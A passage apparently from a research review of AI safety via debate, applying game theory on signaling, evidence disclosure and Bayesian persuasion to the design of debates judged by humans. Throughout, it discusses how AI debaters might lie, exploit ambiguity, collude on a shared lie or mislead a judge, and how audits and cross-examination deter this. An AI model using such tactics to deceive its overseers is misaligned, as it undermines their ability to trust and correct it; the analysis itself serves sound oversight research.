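| 1 | Below 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 10 | Below 0.96 | 0.525 | Below 0.001 |

Even modest lying costs are therefore useful, but a larger conflict of interest requires larger costs. In the equilibria that Kartik studies, the sender reveals nothing if *b* is at least *k* + 0.25. A sender with a bias of 1, for instance, reveals nothing unless *k* is above 0.75. The receiver also needs to know *b* and *k* to correct for the sender's exaggeration. A judge who underestimates how much debaters exaggerate will be misled even though, in principle, the reports contain the truth.

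Kartik's model has one sender. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two senders who know the same facts, want opposite verdicts and face larger penalties for larger lies, which is close to the case of Pro and Con. The model has no babbling equilibrium, but every equilibrium involves some misreporting. In some equilibria the judge still learns everything, but these depend on implausible jumps in the judge's beliefs. In the equilibria Vaccari considers plausible, both senders tell the truth in extreme states and mix truth with lies in close cases.

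A simplified, symmetric example shows why. The right verdict is "yes" if the state is above zero and "no" if it is below, and the judge follows whichever of two conflicting reports is further from zero. Winning adds 1 to a debater's payoff, and a lie of size *d* subtracts *d*². If the state is 0.6 and Pro reports it truthfully, Con must report less than −0.6 to win. That lie would subtract more than 1.44, so Con tells the truth. If the state is 0.3 and Pro is again truthful, a winning lie need subtract only a little more than 0.36, so Con can gain by lying.

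Adding an opponent does not always help the judge. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) compares one biased source with two opposed ones. The second source restrains the first but also distorts information itself. The receiver benefits if the second source's lying costs are high enough, or if the two sources are symmetric and the alternative is the single-source equilibrium chosen by the paper's selection rule. A sufficiently sceptical receiver may learn more from one source alone. A debate designer therefore needs lying to be costly for both debaters, including the critic.

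### Where the costs could come from in training

Kartik and Vaccari take lying costs as given, but in debate something has to create them. The sources Kartik lists include the effort of falsifying information and an intrinsic aversion to lying. A reward for winning does not fall when a false story takes more computation, so effort deters an AI debater from lying only if training penalizes it. Irving and colleagues suspect that humans have an inclination to tell the truth that AI agents may lack. A debater trained only on its reward will therefore avoid lies only if they reduce its chance of winning or incur an explicit penalty.

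Lying is harder than telling the truth mainly because the opponent can refute a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about a photograph that the judge cannot see. The honest debater says that a small rectangle contains a cat's green eye. The liar, who claims the photograph shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit more facts than the last, until the debaters are disagreeing about a single pixel, which the honest debater can reveal.

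The honest debater has a larger advantage when the liar cannot change its story. In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the honest side won 88.9 per cent of six-pixel debates when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent when it did not have to.

In free-text debates between people, liars often avoided being caught. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in late 2019 in which debaters argued over tricky physics questions. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably reach the right answer. Forcing the debaters to focus on one claim at a time helped, but when their earlier words were ambiguous, liars then chose whichever meaning suited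 them.

Their answer was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent as it was just after it wrote a particular statement. The copies cannot communicate with one another, and the questioner can show the judge any inconsistency between their answers. A liar must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the honest debater a fixed account to attack, or improvise and risk contradicting itself. An honest debater's copies can stay consistent by telling the truth. Barnes and colleagues report that the method seemed to help in practice. In the exposure model, it raises *q* without taking much of the judge's time.

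Explicit penalties are another possibility. Irving and colleagues propose instructing judges to punish misleading statements once the opponent has exposed them, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. A developer could also audit a random sample of debates using slower and more reliable methods. By the formula above, if audits are the only deterrent and cover 5 per cent of debates, the penalty must be at least 19 times the value of winning, and higher if audits miss some of the lies they examine. When the penalty is exactly 19 times the value of winning, a debater who is unsure of an honest claim still gains on average by making it, unless an audit would be certain to reject it. If the penalty were 39 times the value of winning, the debater would do better to concede any claim that an audit would be more likely than not to reject.

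An opponent's ability to deter lies by exposing them can also disappear during training. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, which makes lying advantageous again. Training against a pool of earlier versions of the debaters may prevent this, but is not guaranteed to.

### When debaters become more capable than the judge

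A liar is exposed only if the opponent finds the flaw and the judge accepts the objection, so the probability of exposure is the product of those two probabilities. If they are 0.9 and 0.6, the probability of exposure is 0.54, just enough to deter lying in the win-or-lose game. If the judge accepts only half of valid objections, the probability of exposure falls to 0.45 and lying becomes the better strategy.

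Greater capability need not reduce the first probability, since the critic improves along with the liar. Irving and colleagues propose using the same model for both debaters, which keeps them equally strong, and giving each access to the other's earlier internal computations. They argue that this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. But equal strength does not help if an argument is too large for either debater to find its flaw. Buhl and colleagues observe that classic protocols count this failure against the critic.

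The second probability is the greater worry because the judge does not improve with the debaters, though the hope is that she doesn't need to. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, the debaters disagree about a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater must say where the first mistake is and cannot later change the location. The judge then has to decide only whether one statement follows from a few others that both debaters accept, and she may be able to do this without knowing what all the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this unsettling, and ask whether a debater could include a step that looks logical but is not. Stronger debaters would also be better at inventing such steps to object to true claims, so *r* could rise as *q* falls.

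### Is the judge rewarding truth or persuasive skill?

Spence notes that the cost of a signal may be related to one ability and not to another, so the same signal can be informative for some jobs and useless for others. This suggests an objection to debate. How easily a debater can make a convincing case may depend on their skill at persuasion and not on whether they are right, in which case the verdict would show only who argues better.

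The debaters can be two copies of one model. They are then equally persuasive, so a difference in skill cannot decide the debate. The order of speaking might, but the designer can run each debate twice and reverse the order the second time. The only remaining difference between the debaters is the claim each one defends.

Even when the debaters are equally skilled, however, a false claim may be easier to defend than a true one. A judge may favour a falsehood they already half believe over an unfamiliar truth. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made statements that were each true but led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who could only attack this breakdown seemed to do worse than one who set out their own case, which is one reason the later rules have both sides present an argument at the same time.

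Irving and colleagues acknowledge that training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. Rewarding both debaters when both are honest is an obvious way to reduce the danger, but it could make things worse by letting them collude on the same lie. The reply to the objection therefore depends on whether additional skill helps debaters more with finding flaws than with hiding them. If it does, honest debaters will win more often as both sides improve, and if the reverse is true, they will win less often.

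## Does competition force the evidence out?

A judge who can check evidence herself needs no penalty to stop debaters from faking it, but they can still withhold whatever hurts their case. Under the right conditions, though, a sceptical judge can get a single biased debater to disclose all the evidence. Adding an opponent matters most when the judge is less sceptical, or knows less, than those conditions require.

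### Why silence gives a debater away

Suppose a debater has run a program through ten tests and knows how many it passed. Every score from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The debater wants the judge's estimate of the score to be as high as possible. It can either show her the test log, which she can check, or say nothing.

1. If debaters always said nothing, the judge would estimate the average score, 5. A debater with a score of 6 or more would then do better to show the log.
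2. Silence would therefore mean a score of 5 or less, and her estimate after silence would fall to 2.5. Debaters with 3, 4 or 5 would now show the log too.
3. Silence would then mean 0, 1 or 2, with an average of 1, so a debater with 2 would show the log.
4. With only 0 and 1 left, the average is 0.5, and a debater with 1 would show the log.
5. Silence now means a score of 0, and tells the judge as much as the log would.

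Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version of the result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product and a buyer who decides how much of it to buy. The salesman's report must be true but can be as vague as he likes. He can always disclose everything, so the report he chooses must leave the buyer at least as optimistic as full disclosure would. But if the buyer interprets reports correctly, her estimates must average out to the true average quality. If some reports left her more optimistic than full disclosure would, others would have to leave her less optimistic, and the salesman would never choose those. Every report must therefore lead to the same purchase as full disclosure.

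The buyer in this equilibrium assumes the worst that is consistent with what the salesman has told her. There is also an equilibrium in which she ignores him and he tells her nothing useful, but Milgrom excludes it by requiring her to respond sensibly to any report, including one she did not expect. This works because a test log proves the score even if she did not expect to see it. The same requirement would not exclude babbling in cheap talk, where an unexpected message proves nothing.

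### When the judge cannot tell whether evidence exists

Unravelling depends on the judge knowing that there is something to disclose. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests relaxing this assumption by making the number of pieces of data random, but does not pursue the idea.

In the test log example, suppose that half the time nobody has run the tests, and that a debater without a log cannot prove it has none. In equilibrium, debaters with scores of 5 or more show the log. Those with lower scores stay silent, as do those without a log. The judge's estimate after silence is 4.06, so she rates a program that failed every test as nearly average. Even if the log exists nine times out of ten, debaters with scores of 0, 1 and 2 stay silent, and her estimate after silence is 2.16.

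The judge in an AI debate will often be in this position, because she does not know which flaws the debaters have noticed. A designer could help her by recording every test a debater runs and telling her the total. A limit on how much evidence a debater can show causes a similar problem, since it gives the debater an innocent reason for leaving something out.

### How an opponent protects the judge

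Now Pro also faces an opponent, Con, who wants the judge's estimate to be low and has the same log whenever it exists. Pro gains by showing the log if its score is above what the judge would estimate after silence, and Con gains by showing it if the score is below. One of them therefore shows the log unless its score equals her estimate, in which case she is right anyway. This holds whatever she would estimate after silence, so she doesn't need to know how often logs exist or work out what silence means. Even if she assumed a score of 5 whenever nobody showed her a log, she would still see every log with a different score.

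Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study when competition between interested parties forces the evidence out. If the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, competition may be unnecessary. If she lacks the sophistication or the knowledge, competition is not generally enough. For example, two sellers of the same defective product would both keep quiet about the defect. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate her need for sophistication and knowledge.

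This reverses the result for cheap talk, where debaters who have exactly opposed interests and know the same facts cannot help the judge at all. When she can check the evidence, their opposition gives one of them a reason to show her whatever she is missing. The zero-sum reward in debate therefore works well for checkable evidence but badly for claims she must take on trust.

An opponent can only show evidence that it has. Suppose that 60 per cent of programs work, that every broken one fails on some input, and that Con finds such an input with probability *h*. Pro has nothing comparable to show, since no single run proves that a program works. If Con produces a failing input, the judge says "broken", and otherwise she says "works". She is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4*h*, which is 88 per cent when *h* is 0.7. The remaining errors are broken programs whose flaw Con missed. A second critic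 that made different mistakes would catch some of them, but a copy of Con may well miss the same flaws.

Pieces of evidence may also be decisive only together. In the earlier example, two switches are each set by a fair coin toss. A sees one switch and wins if the settings differ, while B sees the other and wins if they match. Suppose each debater can prove the setting it saw or keep quiet. If both keep quiet, the judge can only guess, and neither debater gains by speaking up, because one setting alone does not favour either side. Silence does not look suspicious either, since neither debater has bad evidence to hide. Unravelling requires evidence that is recognisably good or bad for the person holding it.

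Finally, disclosure may be costly. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that under some conditions each sender then discloses less when the others disclose more, and adding a sender can leave the receiver worse off. A sender gains less from correcting the receiver's beliefs if it expects another sender to correct them. If concealment is costly instead, the same expectation makes concealment less worthwhile, so disclosure by one sender encourages the others to disclose. A debate designer who penalises long transcripts may therefore be putting a cost on disclosure when a cost on concealment would work better.

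### Choosing the test before knowing the result

In the models so far, the debater has its evidence before deciding whether to show it. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) introduced Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender commits to a test beforehand and cannot hide the result. Their example is a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and chooses an investigation whose design the judge knows.

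With no investigation, the judge never convicts. With a perfect one, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always reports "guilty" when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. The chance of a "guilty" report is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

Half of the defendants reported as guilty are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. The prosecutor cannot get more convictions, because at least half of those convicted must be guilty and only 30 per cent of all defendants are. The judge understands all this and still convicts 60 per cent of defendants. Her verdicts are right 70 per cent of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

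### A prosecutor and a defence lawyer

Suppose a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal can also commission investigations, including follow-ups to the prosecutor's. After the prosecutor's investigation, the judge thinks a defendant reported as guilty is 50 per cent likely to be guilty. The defence could add a test that identifies a small fraction of the guilty with certainty. The judge would convict those few, but she would then think the other defendants reported as guilty were slightly less than 50 per cent likely to be guilty, so she would acquit them.

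If the judge puts the probability of guilt above zero but below 50 per cent, the prosecutor gains from a further test, and if she puts it at 50 per cent or more but below 100, the defence does. Both lawyers have nothing to add only when the judge knows the truth. Every equilibrium therefore reveals whether the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts 30 per cent of the time. The threat of a reply can be enough to produce this result. If the lawyers take turns, the first does best to reveal everything, because the second would exploit any remaining doubt.

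Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) treat competition between senders more generally. They identify conditions under which competing senders reveal at least as much as colluding ones, as Yachbes and Tardos (2026) recount in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*. The main requirement is that any sender can add to what the others reveal, up to any level of detail the senders could reach together. This requirement fails if only the prosecutor has access to the laboratory. Even when it holds, competing senders may reveal different facts from colluding ones, and those facts may be less useful to the receiver.

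Li and Norman (2021) find that when all the senders provide evidence about the same state and everyone knows how many turns there will be, speaking in turn cannot reveal more than speaking simultaneously. It can reveal less. Suppose two prosecutors both want a conviction. If they choose their investigations simultaneously, there is an equilibrium in which both reveal the whole truth, because neither can undo what the other reveals. If they take turns, the first chooses the investigation that convicts 60 per cent of defendants, and the second has no reason to add anything. Simultaneous choice does not guarantee full revelation, because the 60 per cent outcome is also an equilibrium there.

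### Consulting several misaligned AIs

The lawyers had exactly opposed interests, but AI advisers may agree with a user about some things and have different biases about others. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when a user who consults several such advisers can do as well as she would with one that fully shares her goals.

Their condition concerns the advisers' combined utilities. A utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of the user's action *a* and the state of the world *y*. Let *u* be the user's utility and *U*ᵢ that of adviser *i*. There must be non-negative weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and state

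| ∑ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*) | ≤ ε.

In other words, some weighted average of the advisers' utilities matches the user's to within an error ε, even if no single adviser's does. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by different drug companies. Each model's utility rewards good outcomes for the patient but also favours its sponsor's drug. If every company has a model in the market, the preferences for particular drugs cancel out in the average.

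Biases that the advisers share do not cancel. Suppose two models each get 0.2 extra utility when the doctor prescribes their own sponsor's drug. Averaged over the two models, the extra utility is 0.1 for either drug and zero for prescribing no drug. This does not affect the choice between the drugs, but it favours prescribing one of them over prescribing nothing. The best constant is 0.05, which is off by 0.05 in each case, so ε is 0.05.

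At the start of the game, the AI providers simultaneously commit to conversation rules. Each provider's rule specifies how its model will reply at every point in a conversation. The user observes these rules and chooses her best way of questioning the models. She then holds a separate conversation with each model over a fixed number of rounds and acts on what she has learned. The results cover every Nash equilibrium among the providers, given how the user will respond.

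The main guarantee is that in every such equilibrium the user's expected utility is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her. It holds whenever such an adviser could tell her which action is best given everything that she and the advisers know.

1. Take any equilibrium and suppose that one provider switches to the rule a perfectly aligned adviser would use. The user then does at least as well as she would with that adviser.
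2. She learns the best action and takes it, so the outcome is the same whichever provider switches.
3. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so the weighted average of their utilities does not rise either.
4. That average, adjusted by *c*, is within ε of the user's utility both before and after the switch. The switch can therefore improve her utility by at most 2ε, which means she was already that close.

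Collina and colleagues also prove two versions that do not require the aligned adviser to identify the exact best action. In one, the user evaluates all the models and uses only the best. The 2ε guarantee then holds with no further assumptions, although a perfectly aligned adviser may be unable to tell her everything she needs. In the other, she honestly reports her current estimates in each round and, at the end, usually but not always picks the action that seems best. This version assumes, roughly, that her own information is less useful to her once she has the advisers'. It also adds error terms that shrink slowly as the conversation gets longer. By the paper's formula, with two actions to choose from, the bound on her estimation error falls below 1, the largest error possible, only after more than six million rounds. Actual conversations might converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't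 guarantee it.

Several experiments test whether the condition is plausible. Collina and colleagues used 100 rephrasings of one prompt to create AI raters of ethical scenarios and films. The target for the scenarios was the same model's ratings under the original prompt, and the target for the films was the average human rating. The best weighted average had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best individual rater on the scenarios and about 71 per cent less on the films. A simple average did poorly, and on films it was worse than the best individual rater. In opinion polls, weighted combinations of nine language models' answers also matched individual people better than any single model did. The experiments measure average error, but the theorem requires a close match for every action and state, so the results support the general idea more than the exact condition.

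The paper also simulates the version in which the user picks one model, with at most five or six advisers and a single round of communication. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user's utility never fell below the theoretical bound, though it sometimes equalled it. Going from one adviser to two usually produced a significant improvement.

The advisers have to take account of one another. In another of the paper's examples, a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge's utility is the sum of a prosecutor's and a defence lawyer's. If each lawyer designs their evidence as if the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence uses a test that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge combines the evidence correctly but is right only two thirds of the time, the same as with no evidence, whereas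 in equilibrium she would always be right.

These lawyers care a little about the truth, since the prosecutor values convicting a guilty defendant more than convicting an innocent one. Debaters who care only about winning do not meet the condition, because any weighted average of Pro's and Con's utilities depends only on the verdict, while the judge's utility depends on whether the verdict is correct. The smallest possible ε is then 0.5, which guarantees only an outcome within 1 of the best, and every outcome meets that bound.

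A small shared concern for truth would be enough in theory. Suppose each debater receives 1 for winning and 0.01 for a correct verdict. Their rewards add up to a constant plus 0.02 for a correct verdict, which is the judge's utility on a smaller scale. Collina and colleagues note that the weights on the debaters' rewards may add up to more than 1 without weakening the main guarantee, so each reward can be multiplied by 50 to match the judge's utility exactly, apart from the constant. But this also multiplies any error in the rewards by 50. As with Battaglini's nearly parallel lines, the theory works for almost completely opposed debaters only if everything else is nearly exact.

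### How much can one misaligned adviser tell her?

Yachbes and Tardos study the case without competition and give an upper bound on what the user can gain from a single misaligned adviser. This bound does not tighten the 2ε guarantee of Collina and colleagues. Suppose the user must say whether each of *n* components works, and wants as many correct answers as possible. The adviser knows the truth and wants her to say "works" as often as possible. It commits to a way of reporting, as the prosecutor did.

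Let *R*₀ be the number of answers she would expect to get right with no advice. If the adviser uses a reporting rule that is best for itself, she can expect at most (*n* + *R*₀)/2 correct answers, so its advice closes at most half of the gap between her unaided score and a perfect score of *n*. Since she can always get half the answers right on average without advice, the advice raises her expected score by at most 50 per cent.

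The proof uses a simple strategy that the adviser can always use. The adviser draws a second, imaginary set of components at random from the same prior, then tells the user that one of the two sets is the real one, without saying which. Where the sets differ, the user thinks the component is equally likely to work or not, and she says "works" if she resolves ties in the adviser's favour. The adviser's best strategy must get at least as many "works" answers as this one, and every "works" answer about a broken component is a mistake.

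The paper gives a tighter bound when the components are nearly independent. If they are independent, the user gains nothing, because the adviser can exaggerate about each component separately, as the prosecutor did about a single defendant. When their conditions are related, the user also learns something about the other components from a report about one, which can limit how much the adviser can exaggerate. In an example with six components, the user's expected score rises by about 26 per cent, from 3.1 to 3.9. The lowest valid ceiling on the improvement therefore lies between 26 and 50 per cent.

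### Do AI debaters commit to how they produce evidence?

Collina and colleagues defend the assumption of commitment by arguing that a deployed model has fixed weights, which are expensive to retrain. They add that models without commitment, such as cheap talk, may become more relevant as AI agents start to retain information and adapt over time. But fixed weights amount to a commitment only if the user has measured how the model behaves.

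Commitment by the debaters is less plausible during training, because their weights change in response to the judge's verdicts. If her way of judging stays the same, she is the committed party. A theorem in which the advisers move first and the user adapts to them assumes the opposite order of moves.

A debater may also want to break its commitment after seeing the evidence. *Selected Facts*, which studies senders who choose which true facts to report, finds that commitment is a harmless assumption if the sender's policy gets it the decision it wants in every state. Otherwise the sender may want to depart from the policy once it knows the truth. The prosecutor, for example, would like to replace every "innocent" report with a "guilty" one. A debate protocol can prevent this by automatically running any test a debater names and adding the result to the transcript.

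A concern for reputation could partly replace commitment. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* lists it as a separate reason why a rational receiver might listen to a sender who wants to change her mind. But a debater whose reward covers only the current debate has no reason to protect its reputation.

### Is the judge Bayesian?

The prosecutor's strategy depends on how the judge reasons. If she took every "guilty" report at face value, he would have the investigation report everyone as guilty, and she would reach the right verdict in only 30 per cent of cases. If she convicted only when she was at least 80 per cent sure, he would have to cut the false reports until 80 per cent of the defendants reported as guilty really were. She would then convict 37.5 per cent of defendants and reach the right verdict in 92.5 per cent of all cases. A judge who can credibly demand more proof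 may therefore receive better evidence.

Human judges will often misjudge how much weight a test result deserves, because that depends on how often the test gives a false alarm. A failing input doesn't require this judgment, so Milgrom and Roberts's protection for unsophisticated judges is more relevant to failing inputs than to tests whose reliability the judge must calculate. Trained debaters may also fail to reach the equilibria that these theorems describe, because with several senders, even computing one sender's best response is intractable in general (Hossain and colleagues, 2024, cited by Yachbes and Tardos).

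UK AISI asks whether a receiver who knows that an AI is trying to deceive her could get more information by limiting the form of its messages. In the prosecutor example, the judge could. If she admits only investigations that never report an innocent person as guilty, the prosecutor can win a conviction only when the defendant is guilty. He then does best to choose an investigation that identifies every guilty defendant, so the judge always learns the truth. To enforce this rule, she must be able to verify an investigation's false-alarm rate before admitting it.

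## How accurate is a debate with a fixed number of moves?

In the test log example, the judge learned everything as soon as either debater showed her the log. Often a judge has time to look at only a small part of the evidence, even if she could check any piece of it, and opposing debaters compete over which part she sees. How often she reaches the right verdict depends on how many moves she allows, who makes them, and what she infers from each side's choice of evidence.

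### Five reviews, with time to read two

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) models a debate over five facts. For example, five independent reviews of a program might each come out for or against it, with the right verdict following the majority. The two debaters, Pro and Con, have read all five. The judge has read none, considers all 32 combinations equally likely, and has time for only two. Pro can show the judge favourable reviews and Con unfavourable ones, and neither can forge a review. If the judge could read three, she could always reach the right verdict by asking Pro for three favourable ones, but with two she will sometimes be wrong.

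Suppose first that only Pro speaks. If any two favourable reviews are enough to win, Pro wins wrongly in all ten combinations with exactly two favourable reviews. The judge makes fewer mistakes by numbering the reviews and accepting only a pair from reviews 1, 2 and 3, or the pair 4 and 5. Any three favourable reviews include an accepted pair, so Pro always wins when it should. Pro wins wrongly only when exactly two reviews are favourable and they form an accepted pair, which happens in four combinations. No other rule for a single speaker leads to fewer mistakes.

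All four mistakes favour the speaker. A designer who would rather reject a good program than approve a bad one can therefore let Con speak instead. The judge will then never approve a program whose reviews are mostly negative.

If Pro and Con each show one review at the same time, even the best rule makes five mistakes. Under one such rule, the judge arranges the reviews in a circle, and Con wins if its review is next to Pro's. Suppose only reviews 1 and 2 are favourable, so Con should win. Con needs to show review 5 if Pro shows 1, and review 3 if Pro shows 2, but it has to guess which one Pro will show, so it wins only half the time. This happens in ten combinations, so the rule makes five mistakes on average.

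Speaking in turn removes the guesswork. Pro shows one review, Con replies with one, and the judge applies the following rule.

| Pro opens with review | Con wins only by replying with review |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Pro can win by opening with review 1 only if review 2 is also favourable, because otherwise Con would reply with review 2. Opening with review 2 works only if reviews 3 and 5 are favourable too, so the verdict can depend on three reviews even though the judge reads only two. She makes three mistakes, wrongly ruling for Pro when only reviews 1 and 2 or only reviews 3 and 4 are favourable, and wrongly ruling against Pro when only reviews 1, 3 and 5 are.

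No rule for this procedure can do better than three mistakes. Each opening wins if Pro holds a particular set of reviews, so Pro has at most five winning sets. Pro should win all ten combinations with exactly three favourable reviews. A winning set of three covers one of these combinations. A winning set of two covers three, but also lets Pro win wrongly when it holds only those two. Five sets of three would miss five combinations. Replacing one of them with a set of two gives at least four mistakes, and replacing two gives at least three. Three or more sets of two give at least three wrong wins. An opening that won whatever Con replied would cause five mistakes by itself.

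| Procedure | Fewest mistaken verdicts, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater shows two reviews | 4 |
| Both show one review simultaneously | 5 |
| One shows a review and the other replies | 3 |

When each debater knew the position of only one of two switches and could lie about it, speaking in turn ruined the debate because the second speaker could copy the first. In this model, the second speaker cannot invent a reply, and the judge learns something from its choice.

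### Why the same reply can win or lose

Suppose Pro opens with review 1. Whatever Con replies, the judge has then read one favourable review and one unfavourable one. The three reviews she hasn't read are as likely to favour one side as the other. Going by the content of the two reviews alone, she would therefore give each side a 50 per cent chance of being right, but she also knows how the debaters choose which reviews to show her.

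In the equilibrium that Glazer and Rubinstein describe, Pro opens with its lowest-numbered review to which Con has no winning reply. If there is no such review, Pro opens with its lowest-numbered favourable review. Con gives its lowest-numbered winning reply or, if it has none, its lowest-numbered unfavourable review. After Pro opens with review 1, the judge can therefore reason as follows.

| Con replies with review | What the judge infers | Probability that most reviews are favourable |
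|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pro had no opening that Con could not answer | 20% |
| 3 | Review 2 is favourable | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | Reviews 2 and 3 are both favourable | 100% |

Review 3 is as strong a piece of evidence as review 2, but by using it to answer review 1, Con in effect admits that review 2 does not support its case. Reviews 1 and 2 are therefore favourable and 3 is not, and the judge still knows nothing about 4 and 5. Pro has a majority unless both of those are unfavourable, which gives the 75 per cent.

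As a result, it may be impossible to say which of two arguments is stronger. For example, Pro wins if it opens with 1 and Con replies with 3, and also if it opens with 3 and Con replies with 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal procedure has such pairs. In a procedure with only three mistakes, the five openings have at most eight winning replies between them. There are ten pairs of reviews, so in at least two pairs neither review is a winning reply to the other.

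The judge's inference depends on everyone knowing that Con's reply is the last move. If Con expected another turn, replying with review 4 wouldn't show that it lacked reviews 2 and 3, because Con might be saving them.

Glazer and Rubinstein suspect that people already reason this way. They asked 58 students to imagine a debate over which of two television channels was better, with one expert report for each weekday. The opponent had quoted Tuesday's report, and the students could answer with Wednesday's or Thursday's, both of which favoured their side. About 69 per cent thought Wednesday's was the better reply, although the two reports were equally informative. The samples were small, and they say more experiments are needed.

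They also explain that nobody uses the three-mistake rule in practice because real rules of argument have to be easy to state in ordinary language. Suppose the judge can only sort the five pieces of evidence into a group of two and a group of three, such as reviews by users and reviews by engineers. The best sequential rule she can state is that a reply must come from the same group as the argument it answers, which produces seven mistakes. Requiring a single speaker to show two reviews from the same group produces only four. Letting the other side reply may therefore make the judge less accurate if she can apply only simple rules. An AI judge could easily follow the five-line table, but a designer would still have to work out the equivalent table for a real question.

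### Does the judge need to commit to a rule?

In the counts above, the judge announces a rule and sticks to it. Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a judge who makes no promise and decides as she thinks best after reading the two reviews. The three-mistake rule is still an equilibrium. For example, after an opening with review 1, the probabilities would lead her to side with Con after reply 2 and with Pro after any other reply.

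But the game without commitment has other equilibria. In one that Glazer and Rubinstein call particularly natural, Pro shows its first favourable review in numerical order, and Con shows the next unfavourable one after it. The judge assumes that any reviews Pro skipped are unfavourable and any Con skipped are favourable. She makes seven mistakes, five of them because she sides with Pro whenever review 1 is favourable. In this model, she doesn't need commitment to make the best rule credible. Announcing it is useful because the debaters then know which equilibrium to play.

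Heckett and Conitzer assume commitment and use it to measure how many arguments each side has to choose from. In their example, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually coincided with higher or lower productivity. One of two economists can cite 32 supporting cases and the other 8, but the politician doesn't know which economist has more and has time to check only four from each. Both can supply four, so she can't find out by counting them.

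She can learn more by announcing in advance an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven letters in their names, because the economist with more cases is more likely to have some that qualify. In the simplest version, she ranks all the cases at random, publishes the ranking and asks each side for one case. The higher-ranked case comes from the economist with 32 cases 80 per cent of the time. If she instead ranks sets of four cases and asks each side for one set, the economist with 32 cases can choose from 35,960 sets and the other from only 70, so the right side wins 99.8 per cent of the time on average.

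This method works even if neither side knows what the other could submit. If both sides do know, a more elaborate rule raises the accuracy above 99.99 per cent. But the rules are unwieldy. If there were 200 historical periods to draw on, the politician's table of verdicts would have about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. In general, deciding whether a game of this kind has an error-free rule is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The rankings also favour the side with more valid arguments, so they help only when that side is right.

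### Who should have to prove what?

The five-review debate produces mistakes because Pro can show reviews but cannot make claims about the ones it has no time to show. Glazer and Rubinstein mention a procedure without this restriction that produces no mistakes.

1. Pro names three reviews that it says are favourable.
2. Con wins if it can show that one of the three is unfavourable. Otherwise Pro wins.

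If most of the reviews are favourable, Pro can name three favourable ones, and Con can't point to an unfavourable one among them. Otherwise, any three reviews Pro names include an unfavourable one, and Con shows it to the judge. The judge reads at most one review. The same procedure would work for 1,001 reviews, with Pro naming 501 and the judge reading at most one. It depends on Con knowing what the reviews say.

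The procedure shifts the burden of proof, which determines who loses if neither side shows anything decisive. The single speaker had to establish its case, but here Pro's claim stands unless Con refutes it. Lipman and Seppi (1995), as Glazer and Rubinstein summarise them, reach a similar conclusion for debaters who can make claims and also present evidence against their opponent's claims. Even if the debaters can prove only a little, there is an equilibrium in which the judge believes one party unless the other refutes it. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a related problem with no opponent, in which the listener hears a speaker's message and can then check at most one of two facts.

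The judge may also not know how much evidence each side has, which weakens the inference from silence. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994), an arbitrator must decide how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. Each side may have learned facts about the right amount, but neither can prove that it has nothing more to report. Shin finds equilibria in which each side reports only what helps it, and the arbitrator still has a simple rule to follow.

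Evidence can also be harder for one side to produce. In *The War of Information*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) model advocates who pay for the information they provide, with no fixed last move, and conclude that the burden of proof should favour the advocate with the higher costs. For example, showing that a program works on every input takes far more effort than showing one input on which it fails. By that reasoning, the judge should presume that the program works unless Con finds a failure, provided that Con is competent to look for one.

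### Feature debates

Kovařík and Carey define a general debate game that allows more moves and numerical answers. The outcome *o* is the answer given by the better-rewarded debater. The debate error, τ(*q*, *w*, *o*), is the distance between *o* and the true answer to question *q* in world *w*. For a yes/no question, the error is either 0 or 1. They call a debate ε-truth promoting if no equilibrium leads to an error above ε in any possible world. A weaker condition averages the error over worlds.

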